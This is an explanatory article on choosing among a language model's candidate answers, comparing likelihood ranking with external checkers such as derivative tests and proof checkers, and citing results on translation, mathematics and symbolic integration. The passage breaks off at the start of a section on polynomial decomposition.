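# Reranking model outputs with an external verifier instead of model likelihood: when it helps and when it fails

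## What does it mean to rerank a model's outputs with an external checker?

Reranking means generating several complete answers to one problem and then choosing among them, usually by a different measure from the one that guided their generation. The generator is a sequence model, a program (nowadays a neural network) that produces text, code or formulas one small piece at a time and assigns a probability to each piece. The user can keep the answer with the highest probability under the model, or use an external verifier, which checks each finished answer by a procedure that ignores the model's probabilities. For example, a computer algebra system can differentiate a proposed integral, and a test suite can run a proposed program.

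### From token probabilities to a pool of candidates

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a word fragment, a digit or an operator sign, and a language model typically has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them to choose from. At each position the network computes one real number per token, its logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out how these local probabilities fix the probability of a whole output y for an input x:

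p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, called the log-probability or likelihood of the output. Each extra token adds a negative number, so ranking by the sum favours short outputs. *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (Vassertail and Levy, 2022) describes the usual remedy in machine translation: divide the sum by the number of tokens and rank by the average.

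Getting more than one candidate requires a search or some randomness. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position and produces a single answer. That answer may not be the most probable one overall, because a slightly less probable first token can lead to much more probable continuations. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the k most probable partial outputs. It extends each one by every token in the vocabulary, keeps the best k results, and repeats until it has k finished outputs. No two are identical, but *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019) notes that they often differ only in punctuation and small changes of word form. Beam search still suits translation, but developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, according to Aboulalaâ.

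Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Generating N outputs this way gives N candidates, some of which may be identical.

A setting called temperature changes the token probabilities before sampling. It divides every logit by a number T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as T grows, the tokens approach equal probability. A low temperature therefore produces a pool of similar, high-probability answers, while a high temperature produces a more varied pool with more nonsense.

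### One integral, worked by hand

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a neural network to integrate functions by treating the task as translation from a function to its integral. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, then tested the same network on very simple inputs. For 17cos(83x), a beam search of width ten ranked the incorrect answer sin(83x)/17 first.

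The derivative of sin(83x) is 83cos(83x), so the derivative of the model's answer is (83/17)cos(83x), or about 4.88cos(83x). The problem called for 17cos(83x). At x = 0 the two functions equal about 4.88 and 17, so the answer fails. The candidate (17/83)sin(83x) passes because its derivative is (17/83) × 83 × cos(83x) = 17cos(83x). The test will find this candidate anywhere in the pool, even in last place, but can only reject everything if the pool doesn't contain it.

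Log-probability scores the same pair without checking the derivative. Lample and Charton write each operator before its operands and spell an integer as a sign followed by its digits, so the wrong answer takes 10 tokens and the right one 14. If, for illustration, a model gave every token in both a probability of 0.9, the wrong answer would have probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and the right one 0.9¹⁴, about 0.23. Summed log-probability would rank the wrong answer higher because it is shorter, and the per-token averages would be equal.

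Correct answers also come in many forms. Adding 5 to a correct integral doesn't change its derivative, so the test accepts that version too. For one differential equation, Lample and Charton list the ten candidates their model returned, with average log-probabilities from −0.047 to −0.232. All ten were valid solutions, equivalent up to the choice of a constant, so their ranking by likelihood reflected no difference in correctness.

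### Filtering, ranking and resampling

Researchers use "verifier" for tools that do different jobs. Here, a checker is a verifier that accepts or rejects an answer, and a scorer is one that rates an answer on a scale, for example with a learned estimate of its quality. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make a similar distinction between verification, which judges each candidate on its own, and ranking, which compares candidates with each other.

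Filtering applies a checker to every candidate and discards those that fail. One candidate, several or none may remain, so filtering needs another rule to select an output. One simple rule is to return the remaining candidate with the highest model likelihood, which uses likelihood only to break ties.

Ranking scores each candidate and returns the one with the highest score. When the candidates are N samples, this is best-of-N, which *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) defines for any generator and any scoring function. If all N candidates are wrong, ranking still returns one of them without warning, unless it also requires a minimum score.

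Resampling draws and checks one candidate at a time until one passes, rather than starting with a fixed pool. The survey by Welleck and colleagues gives the example of sampling strings until one is valid JSON, a strict data format. The model's probabilities still determine how likely each valid string is to be returned. If each draw passes with probability q, the loop takes 1/q draws on average, so a pass rate of 1% means about a hundred attempts, and a pass rate of zero means the loop never ends. In practice people cap the number of attempts. A capped loop returns the same result as a filter that takes the first passing candidate from a pool of that size, but it stops early on easy problems.

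Reranking depends on how good the verifier is. A checker is exact if it accepts every output that meets the stated specification and no others; otherwise it is imperfect. Stroebl and colleagues count proof checkers as free of false positives, meaning wrong answers that pass, and class unit tests and language model judges as imperfect because they let some through. The derivative test is exact in principle but slightly less so in software, because the program has to decide whether two expressions are equal and may run out of time. Welleck and colleagues counted timeouts on the integration problems as correct answers. This rule is fair for a study of failures, since it can only undercount them, but poor for anyone who intends to use the answers.

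### The ceiling on selection

Two things have to go right for a reranked answer to be correct. The pool must contain a correct candidate, and the selection rule must pick one:

P(success) = P(the pool contains a correct candidate) × P(a correct one is chosen, given that the pool contains one)

The first factor is the coverage of the pool, also written pass@N for a pool of N samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) divide the problem in the same way in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 100 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. At least one sample was correct for 82.9% of the problems. They tried majority voting and learned reward models to choose one answer per problem, and one of these methods got 40.5% right. Dividing 40.5 by 82.9 gives about 0.49 for the second factor, which means that selection missed the correct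 answer in about half of the problems where the pool contained one.

A single pool of samples per problem is enough to estimate coverage at any size up to that of the pool. If C of a problem's N samples are correct, the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one correct sample is one minus the fraction of size-k subsets that contain only wrong samples. With ten samples, two of them correct, 56 of the 120 possible subsets of three contain only wrong samples, so the chance is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Brown and colleagues average this probability over problems.

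No selection rule can have accuracy higher than coverage, the fraction of problems for which the pool contains a correct candidate. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) give essentially the following proof in *LLM-as-an-Improver*. For each problem, let H be 1 if the pool contains a correct candidate and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the chosen candidate is correct and 0 otherwise. The chosen candidate comes from the pool, so S can never exceed H. Averaging over problems, accuracy can never exceed coverage. This holds for every verifier and does not require the samples to be independent. An exact checker that examines the whole pool achieves accuracy equal to coverage because it selects a correct candidate whenever there is one. Selecting by likelihood does so only if the most probable candidate is correct whenever any candidate is.

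The same bound applies when quality is a matter of degree. Vassertail and Levy reranked beams of five English-to-German translations and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Choosing by average log-probability scored 28.23, choosing with a reranker trained to predict BLEU scored 28.51, and a blend of the two scored 28.69. An oracle that used the human translation to pick the best of the same five scored 32.93, so the blend recovered about a tenth of the gain available from better selection.

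Reranking can't produce an answer better than the best candidate in the pool, so improving on that candidate requires generating more. Tomihari and Ichikawa feed the verifier's criticisms back to the model, which writes up to three new candidates (a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a fresh attempt) before a second round of selection. This method beat selection from the original pool in nine of sixteen combinations of model and benchmark. On some programming problems, it found a correct solution when every original candidate was wrong.

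### Why checking can be cheaper than answering

A checker is worth having only if checking an answer takes less work than solving the problem, and for integrals the difference is large. Differentiation follows a fixed rule for each operator, so a program can work through the expression once, which Lample and Charton call "always possible and extremely fast". Integration has no such set of rules. A full description of the Risch algorithm, the basis of modern methods, takes more than 100 pages, and some functions, such as exp(x²), have no integral in terms of the usual functions. Lample and Charton used this difference to make training data by generating random functions, differentiating them, and storing each derivative as a problem with the original function as its solution. They checked their model's answers with SymPy, a free computer algebra library that could itself find only 30% of the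 integrals in a test set built this way.

Proofs are also easier to check than to find. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, and its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. Finding the proof means choosing the steps, and with ten plausible moves at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. The checker checks only the sequences that are proposed.

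Even fast checks add up over many candidates. Welleck and colleagues timed SymPy on 3,000 integration problems. Checking one candidate per problem took about 5 minutes, checking ten took 28 minutes, and checking fifty took two and a quarter hours, with a worst case of nearly 42 hours. Many tasks have no fast, exact check. For example, judging whether a translation is faithful takes much the same skill as translating.

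### Where reranking came from

Reranking began in speech recognition, as a way to postpone judgements that required a lot of computation. *The N-Best Algorithm* (Chow and Schwartz, 1989) showed how a recogniser could output the N most likely sentences instead of one, so that a separate language-understanding program could work down the list until it found a sentence it could interpret. *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses* (Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues, 1991) used one recogniser to propose the list and others to rescore it, then combined the scores. Researchers later applied the idea to machine translation. *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004) picked translations from such lists using a weighted combination of many linguistic features, while *Discriminative Reranking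 for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) trained the reranker itself. These methods all relied on scorers because there was no exact test of a transcript or a translation. Integrals can be checked exactly, and in 2019 Lample and Charton counted one as solved if differentiating any candidate in the beam gave back the original function. Mathematical word problems lacked such a test, so researchers returned to learned scorers. The survey by Welleck and colleagues cites Cobbe and colleagues (2021), and later Lightman and colleagues, for training models to estimate the probability that a solution is correct and ranking samples by that estimate.

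## Why is a model's own probability a weak guide to which answer is correct?

A language model gives high probability to text that resembles its training data. Correct answers often resemble that data, but so do common mistakes, stock phrases and very short replies. An answer's log-probability combines these influences in one number, so a high value can reflect familiar wording or brevity rather than correctness.

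### What the number measures

Training adjusts a model to give more probability to the texts in its training set. For an input x paired with an output y, training reduces the loss −log p(y | x), and likelihood ranking later scores outputs by log p(y | x). The loss has no term for whether y is correct. If a mistake follows a question in the data as often as the right answer does, a model that has learned the data perfectly gives both the same probability.

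The sum of token log-probabilities also weights every token equally, although a single token can decide whether a solution is correct. Suppose two solutions differ only in one sign, and the model gives the right sign a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2. The correct solution then leads by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in log-probability. Real candidates differ in wording throughout, which also affects their log-probabilities. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) puts the typical gap between alternative blocks of sampled text at tens of units, which would easily outweigh the 1.4 from the sign.

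Many developers follow this stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. If a checker assigns the reward, the probabilities start to reflect correctness too, though they still depend on wording and length.

A model can also assign high probability to a wrong answer, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Once the model has written down a wrong equation, correct arithmetic on it is about as predictable as correct arithmetic on the right one. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives the example of a solution to a quadratic equation with an error in the first step and none after it. The later steps had about the same average log-probability as steps that followed correct reasoning. Repetitive text is even more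 predictable. When Kang and colleagues sampled solutions to competition problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average log-probability tended to favour responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself.

### Short outputs and divided probability

Summed log-probability favours short outputs, so an empty output, which consists only of the end-of-text token, has a large advantage. Suppose a translation model gives that token a probability of only 0.001 at the first position, and gives each of the 20 tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation has probability 0.7²⁰, about 0.0008, so the empty one scores higher. At the same probability per token, a good translation of 40 tokens would have a probability of less than one in a million.

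Ranking by average log-probability per token removes the advantage of short responses but can favor long ones instead. On LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems, Kang and colleagues found that longer responses tended to have higher average log-probability, regardless of quality.

A model also splits its probability for an answer among the different ways of reaching it. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by three routes with probability 0.2 each, and a wrong answer by one route with probability 0.3. The right answer has a total probability of 0.6, but the most probable single output is wrong. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) uses a similar example to explain failures in mathematics and physics. Majority voting, which samples many outputs and returns the most common final answer, counts all three routes toward the right answer. Ranking by log-probability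 compares each route separately, so it picks the wrong answer whenever that answer is among the samples.

### Search errors and model errors

A system can return a bad output because of a search error or a model error. In a search error, the decoding procedure misses an output that the model scores higher than the one it returned. In a model error, the model scores a wrong output above a correct one. Scoring a known correct answer with the model helps distinguish the two. If it scores higher than the returned output, the search missed it and a wider search may help. If it scores lower, a better search will tend to return wrong answers more reliably.

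In the 2010s, neural machine translation researchers found that wider beams, which should reduce search errors, produced translations with higher probability but lower quality. This became known as the beam search curse. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) credit the observation to Koehn and Knowles (2017) and describe reproducing it with their own translation models. Quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and then dropped sharply.

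Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, explained much of the drop by eliminating search errors. Their program first uses beam search to find one complete translation, then works through all possible translations token by token. Because adding a token can only lower the log-probability, the program can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete translation found so far. When nothing remains to explore, the current best is certain to be the most probable translation.

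Exact search finds the output a model considers most probable. In a test translating 2,169 English sentences into German, it scored 2.1 on BLEU, while beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3, despite missing the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Exact search scored so low because the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Beam search did better because it often failed to find these empty translations. A larger and stronger translation system still ranked the empty output first for 25.8% of sentences.

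Length accounts for most of this collapse. On the 48% of the test set that Stahlberg and Byrne used to study length, exact search scored 27.2 when it ranked translations by total log-probability and 36.4 when it ranked them by average log-probability per token. Beam search scored 36.3 with the same averaging and 37.0 without it. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that averaging corrects the length of translations but doesn't repair the underlying model. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which human ratings of texts of the same length rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell.

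### Why grammar correction escapes the curse

Stahlberg and colleagues ran the same comparison on grammar correction, using the same type of network. Quality levelled off at a beam size of about 10 and did not fall with wider beams. Beyond that size, beam search always found the most probable correction. In translation, beam search missed the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair, even with a beam size of 500.

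They attribute the contrast to ambiguity, since a sentence has many good translations but usually only a few good corrections. To measure ambiguity, they took several human-written outputs for each sentence, counted the edits needed to turn one into another, and divided by the outputs' length. By this measure, translation was much more ambiguous than grammar correction, and within each task, the more ambiguous sentences caused more search errors. In grammar correction, the most probable output held 40% of the total probability on average. For nearly all the translated sentences, even the thousand most probable outputs found by beam search together held less than half.

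This result limits the case against likelihood, because the most probable output can be a good choice when a task allows few acceptable ones. A mathematics problem may have only one correct final answer, but a model can write the working in many ways, so its probability is spread across many full solutions, much as it is across the acceptable translations of a sentence.

### Is the most probable output the right target?

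Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz attributed much of the problem to the rule for choosing an output, maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which returns the most probable one. They argued that a model can describe the range of good translations well even if its single most probable translation is poor.

To test this, they drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, and better than beam search outputs did. The models spread probability over so many translations that, on German and English news text, all 1,000 samples together covered less than 10% of it. Many sets of samples contained no empty translation, and those that did contained 1.2 on average. The most probable output can therefore be empty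 even if empty outputs appear only about once in a thousand samples.

Eikema and Aziz proposed returning the sample that is most similar, on average, to the other samples, a rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding. They tested it with 30 samples per sentence and scored the results with METEOR, which measures similarity to a human translation. On text from outside the training set, the rule averaged 26.0 for Nepali and Sinhala, compared with 24.3 for beam search, but it scored lower than beam search for German, at 34.4 compared with 37.1. Using the human translation to choose the best of the 30 samples beat beam search in both cases, scoring 28.9 for Nepali and Sinhala and 38.3 for German.

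The new rule was not a clear improvement, but the pools contained better translations than beam search had found. Both sides of the debate give a reason not to trust the most probable output. Eikema and Aziz also give a reason to keep sampling from the model and look for a better way to choose among the samples.

### Four comparisons in current language models

Translation models from 2019 are small and specialised, so general language models may not share their faults. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested the link between log-probability and correctness in 14 models of up to about 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Olmo3 families. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were trained further to follow instructions. The tests used up to 500 prompts from each of six datasets, covering competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level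 science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval).

They generated answers by eight methods. Four change how each token is chosen: low-temperature sampling, and top-k, top-p and epsilon sampling, which exclude improbable tokens. Beam search and best-of-N by log-probability look for the most probable complete output. The other two are versions of power sampling, which makes probable complete outputs more likely without always choosing the top one.

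Zenn and Geiping then compared probability with correctness at four levels. At the dataset level, they kept the model and method fixed and compared answers to different prompts. Higher probability usually went with higher accuracy. This relationship was strongest on MATH500 and held for the instruction-trained models on nearly every dataset, but it reversed for base models on IFEval. The correlations look stronger than they would for individual answers because they were computed after sorting the answers into ten groups by log-probability and averaging within each group. A rank correlation on the ungrouped answers gave the same pattern with less extreme values.

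Zenn and Geiping tested individual methods by changing a setting such as the temperature or the number of samples. The change nearly always produced more probable outputs, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. They also compared each method with sampling at a temperature of 0.25. No method reliably beat this baseline across the datasets, even with its best setting chosen in hindsight.

Reranking chooses among answers to the same prompt, so a model's probability is useful for reranking only if it tracks correctness among those answers. To test this, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25. For each prompt, they calculated the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness, where 1 is the strongest agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlations were centred on zero for five of the six datasets, and only MATH500 had a positive average.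 Zenn and Geiping plot these results but do not state the averages.

The correlation between likelihood and correctness tended to be higher for prompts where more of the 32 responses were correct, although the results varied widely. Likelihood was therefore most useful on prompts where a random choice would also have done well. Weighting votes by probability mostly gave lower accuracy than ordinary majority voting on these samples.

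Responses sampled at a low temperature resemble each other, which makes a correlation harder to detect in this test. Zenn and Geiping capped responses at 3,072 tokens and ran the main tests with Qwen3's long reasoning mode turned off, so larger models that reason at length might behave differently.

### Why a signal can help with abstention but not with ranking

Log-probability can predict correctness across different prompts even when it doesn't among repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 80% of the candidates are correct and every candidate has a log-probability close to −10. On hard questions, 20% are correct and every candidate is close to −30. Assume also that the small differences in log-probability within any one question are unrelated to correctness.

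Across all the candidates, log-probability and correctness have a correlation of about 0.6. A system can use this to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is likely to be wrong. If it answers only when the log-probability is above −20, it answers the easy questions and gets 80% of them right, compared with 50% if it answers every question.

The same signal is useless for choosing among candidates, because log-probability in this example measures the difficulty of the question, which all its candidates share. The most probable candidate is correct on 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, the same as a random choice. With ten independent candidates per question, an exact checker would find a correct answer for nearly all the easy questions and for 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the hard ones.

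### Self-certainty, a better internal signal

Log-probability uses only the probability of the tokens that appear in the answer. Kang and colleagues proposed a measure called self-certainty, which uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen at each position:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × p(j | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and V is the vocabulary size. The outer sum runs over positions in the answer and the inner sum over every token j in the vocabulary. If every token at a position has probability 1/V, the position scores zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the position scores about 2.1. Every token has equal weight, so the score mostly depends on how little probability the model gives to the tokens it doesn't use.

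Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 64 samples per problem. On LiveBench-Math, selection by average log-probability stopped improving after about 16 samples, while selection by self-certainty kept improving up to 64. Self-certainty also had little bias toward long responses. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the response with the highest self-certainty out of 64 was correct 56.7% of the time, compared with 48.0% for greedy decoding. Taking the first readable answer scored 49.1%, so a small part of this gain came from discarding responses without a readable answer.

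Majority voting did better on the same problems, scoring 63.4%. Giving extra votes to responses with higher self-certainty raised this to 64.1%. Self-certainty is more valuable in tasks like programming, where voting is impossible because two correct programs rarely have identical text. It beat greedy decoding there for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Coder.

The near-zero correlations that Zenn and Geiping found are for log-probability, so they aren't direct evidence against self-certainty. Talwar and colleagues cite later work by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that trained models with their own confidence as the only reward. On problems like those used in training, these models did as well as models rewarded for correct answers. This suggests that a model's confidence contains useful information, though training a model is a different test from choosing among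 its finished answers.

### Power sampling and the case for likelihood

The strongest evidence for likelihood comes from power sampling. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescaled the results to sum to one. At α = 4, an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Low-temperature sampling does something similar to each token separately, but ignores what comes later. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which has probability 0.45 and only one possible continuation, or with token B, which has probability 0.55 and two equally likely continuations. The three complete outputs have probabilities of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. Squaring and rescaling them gives the output that begins with A a probability of 0.57. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the first token's probabilities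 alone, which gives A only 0.40. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives the example of "what is 2+2?", where the model is more likely to start with a guess than with a plan, although a plan leads more reliably to the right answer. Power sampling favours the plan in this example, while low-temperature sampling favours the guess.

Exact power sampling would require the probability of every possible output, so Karan and Du approximated it by repeated revision. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that position. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours higher probability. After ten rounds, it moves on to the next block. This process generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

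Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 49.8% to 70.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 40.0% to 50.8% for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Low temperature alone reached 69.0%, 62.8% and 47.8%, so power sampling added between 3 and 8 points to that. With power sampling, the two Qwen models came within 4 points of versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics on MATH500, and beat them on HumanEval. Karan and Du got their best results at α = 4 and noted that maximising likelihood outright is not necessarily best for reasoning.

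*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), which builds on this work, claims that more probable continuations of a prompt tend to be correct more often, based on evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on outputs that were already likely under the base model. Zenn and Geiping's results on MATH500 fit this claim, with a positive average correlation between probability and correctness within prompts. Their results on the other five datasets don't support it as a general rule.

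Talwar and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the power distribution. They compared Power-SMC, a faster approximation that extends many partial outputs in parallel, with simple selection by log-probability. Their pruned search extends 16 partial outputs at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved.

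| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| One sample at temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-N by summed log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Pruned search | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |

Selecting answers by likelihood recovered much of the gain from Power-SMC, and the pruned search recovered nearly all of it. For the base model, ranking answers by the sum of their token log-probabilities did no better than taking one low-temperature sample, while ranking by the average added 4 points. On GPQA, Power-SMC differed from low-temperature sampling by less than 1.5 points for every model, and it did worse for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct.

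Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results for that model. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached 43.6% on MATH500, less than with Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short outputs. The approximate methods had avoided this length bias because they never came close to the power distribution, much as search errors had kept beam search from showing the same bias in translation.

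Yang and colleagues combined power weighting with voting. They drew eight responses per problem from each of three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using programming, mathematics and physics problems, and multiplied each response's vote by the cube of its probability, which corresponds to α = 4. If one response's log-probability is 10 higher than another's, its vote counts e³⁰ times as much, so a single response often decides the result.

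Yang and colleagues found that weighting each response's vote by its raw probability lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with equal votes. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 34.1% to 15.7% on olympiad mathematics, below its 21.5% with a single response. The weighted vote still beat a single response in seven of the nine combinations, by 1.6 to 5.7 points. The researchers then replaced the raw probabilities with capped weights based on each response's rank in its pool. This matched or beat equal voting in six combinations and never fell more than about one point below it.

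## How much does an exact checker gain over ranking by probability?

If an exact checker and a likelihood ranking choose from the same pool of candidates, the checker's gain is the share of problems for which the most probable candidate is wrong and another candidate is right. On integration problems alone, the gain from checking ten candidates ranges from zero to about 40 percentage points. Many experiments don't measure this gain directly, because they compare a single answer from a narrow search with a checked pool from a wider search.

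### Differential equations and integrals

Lample and Charton also trained their network to solve differential equations, which relate an unknown function y to its derivatives. First-order equations involve only the first derivative, y′, while second-order equations also involve the second. To check a candidate solution, a program substitutes it for y and tests whether the equation holds.

One of their examples is xy′ − y + x = 0, with the reference solution x log(c/x) for a constant c. A model might return cx − x log(x) instead. Its derivative is c − log(x) − 1, so xy′ is cx − x log(x) − x. Subtracting y leaves −x, and adding x gives zero, so the candidate is correct even though it looks different from the reference.

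The table gives, for three beam widths, the percentage of 5,000 held-out problems for which at least one candidate in the beam was correct. Width 1 is greedy decoding.

| Problem type | Width 1 | Width 10 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals that SymPy can find | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Integrals made by differentiating random functions | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| First-order differential equations | 77.6 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
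| Second-order differential equations | 43.0 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

There was little room for improvement on integration, but the failure rate on second-order differential equations fell from 57.0% to 18.8%. Lample and Charton link this drop to the larger number of equivalent solutions these equations have.

The improvement also moved the network from behind Mathematica, a commercial algebra system, to ahead of it. On 500 second-order equations, Mathematica solved 61.6% with a limit of 30 seconds per equation. The network solved 40.8% with greedy decoding and 81.0% with a checked beam of 50. The network had an advantage because the test equations came from the same generator as its training data.

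Going from width 1 to width 50 both widens the search and adds checking, so these results don't isolate the effect of the checker. A wider beam can change which output ranks first, so accuracy might rise or fall even without a checker. A cleaner test would use a beam of 50 and compare the accuracy of the top candidate with the accuracy when any of the 50 can count as correct. Lample and Charton point out that a wider beam can also drop a valid candidate in favour of invalid ones with higher log-probability. Accuracy still rose with beam width for every problem type, whereas wide beams often lower quality in translation. Counting any correct candidate removes the penalty for ranking a wrong one first.

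### Separating selection from search

Welleck and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of selection in their tests of the integration network. With their default beam of ten, they measured how often the top candidate failed and how often all ten failed. Both rates come from the same candidates, so the difference between them is the gain from checking. Their results with 50 candidates used a wider beam, so they also include some effect of the search.

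The table gives the percentage of problems on which the network failed. The coefficients k and m are random numbers between 1 and 100. Each sum combines functions that the network had integrated correctly individually.

| Function to integrate | Top candidate | All 10 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k·x | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k·x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| k·exp(mx) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k·cos(mx) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
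| Sum of two powers of x | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Sum of three powers of x | 99.5 | 97.5 | 91.3 |
| Sum of two held-out problems | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |

The integral of k·x⁴² is (k/43)x⁴³, and the network's wrong answers often had the right form but the wrong coefficient. For 88x⁴², its top candidate was 8x⁴³. For 53x⁴², it was (x⁴⁴ + x)/x, which simplifies to x⁴³ + 1 and has the derivative 43x⁴². Other candidates in the beam often had the right coefficient, so checking ten of them found a correct answer for 87% of the problems on which the top candidate failed.

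Failures on sums of powers were harder to fix. The network could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, but its top answer for their sum was x²⁰⁵/205, which has one term instead of two and an exponent that matches neither of the correct ones. Checking ten candidates fixed only 15% of the failures on sums of two powers, and checking 50 added little, because for most of these problems none of the candidates was correct.

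A larger pool of candidates can help even when checking ten gains little. For sums of two held-out problems, checking ten candidates lowered the failure rate by only half a percentage point, but checking 50 cut it by more than half.

Timeouts may inflate some of these gains, because they counted as correct answers in every test except the one with 50 candidates on sums of held-out problems. A larger pool is more likely to include a timeout, so the measured failure rate can fall even if every candidate is wrong. The simplest functions caused few timeouts, which makes the result for k·x⁴² more reliable than those for long sums. Timeouts might also explain why, with 50 candidates, the network failed less often on sums of four powers (86.2%) than on sums of three (91.3%).

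### How far down the correct answers can be

Welleck and colleagues then widened the beam to 500 for the simple functions. On k·exp(mx), the top candidate was wrong about 30% of the time, while all 500 candidates were wrong 3% of the time. The correct answer was often near the bottom of the list.

Judging by the candidates' probabilities, the ranking gave little help. When the 500 candidates included a correct answer, the top candidate had an average probability of about 0.92, roughly 260,000 times the last one's 0.0000035. Random sampling would need about 290,000 draws on average to produce a particular answer that improbable, and most of those draws would repeat more probable answers. Beam search can reach such an answer in a list of 500 because it returns distinct outputs.

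The top candidate's probability also did not help predict failure. It averaged 0.94 when none of the 500 candidates was correct, slightly higher than when the pool contained a correct answer. In both cases the 500 candidates held more than 99% of the total probability, so the model must have assigned a very low probability to any correct answer outside the pool.

Welleck and colleagues also scored a reference solution alongside the candidates for held-out integrals that SymPy could solve. When the top candidate was wrong, the reference scored lower in 91.6% of cases, which points to model errors rather than search errors.

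Better search could help a system with a checker more than one that ranks by probability. When all ten candidates were wrong, the network scored the reference solution below all ten in 65.2% of cases. In the other 34.8%, it scored the reference above at least one candidate, but beam search had missed the reference. A better search could have put it in the pool, where a checker would have accepted it. These figures cover only one written form of each solution, so they don't rule out search errors involving other correct forms.

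### Polynomials with uncertain signs

A checked beam is especially useful when the model gets most of an answer right and is unsure about a few tokens. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (Lee, Huh and colleagues, 2025) studies polynomial decomposition, which has this pattern. The task is to find simpler polynomials that produce a given expanded polynomial when one is substituted into another.

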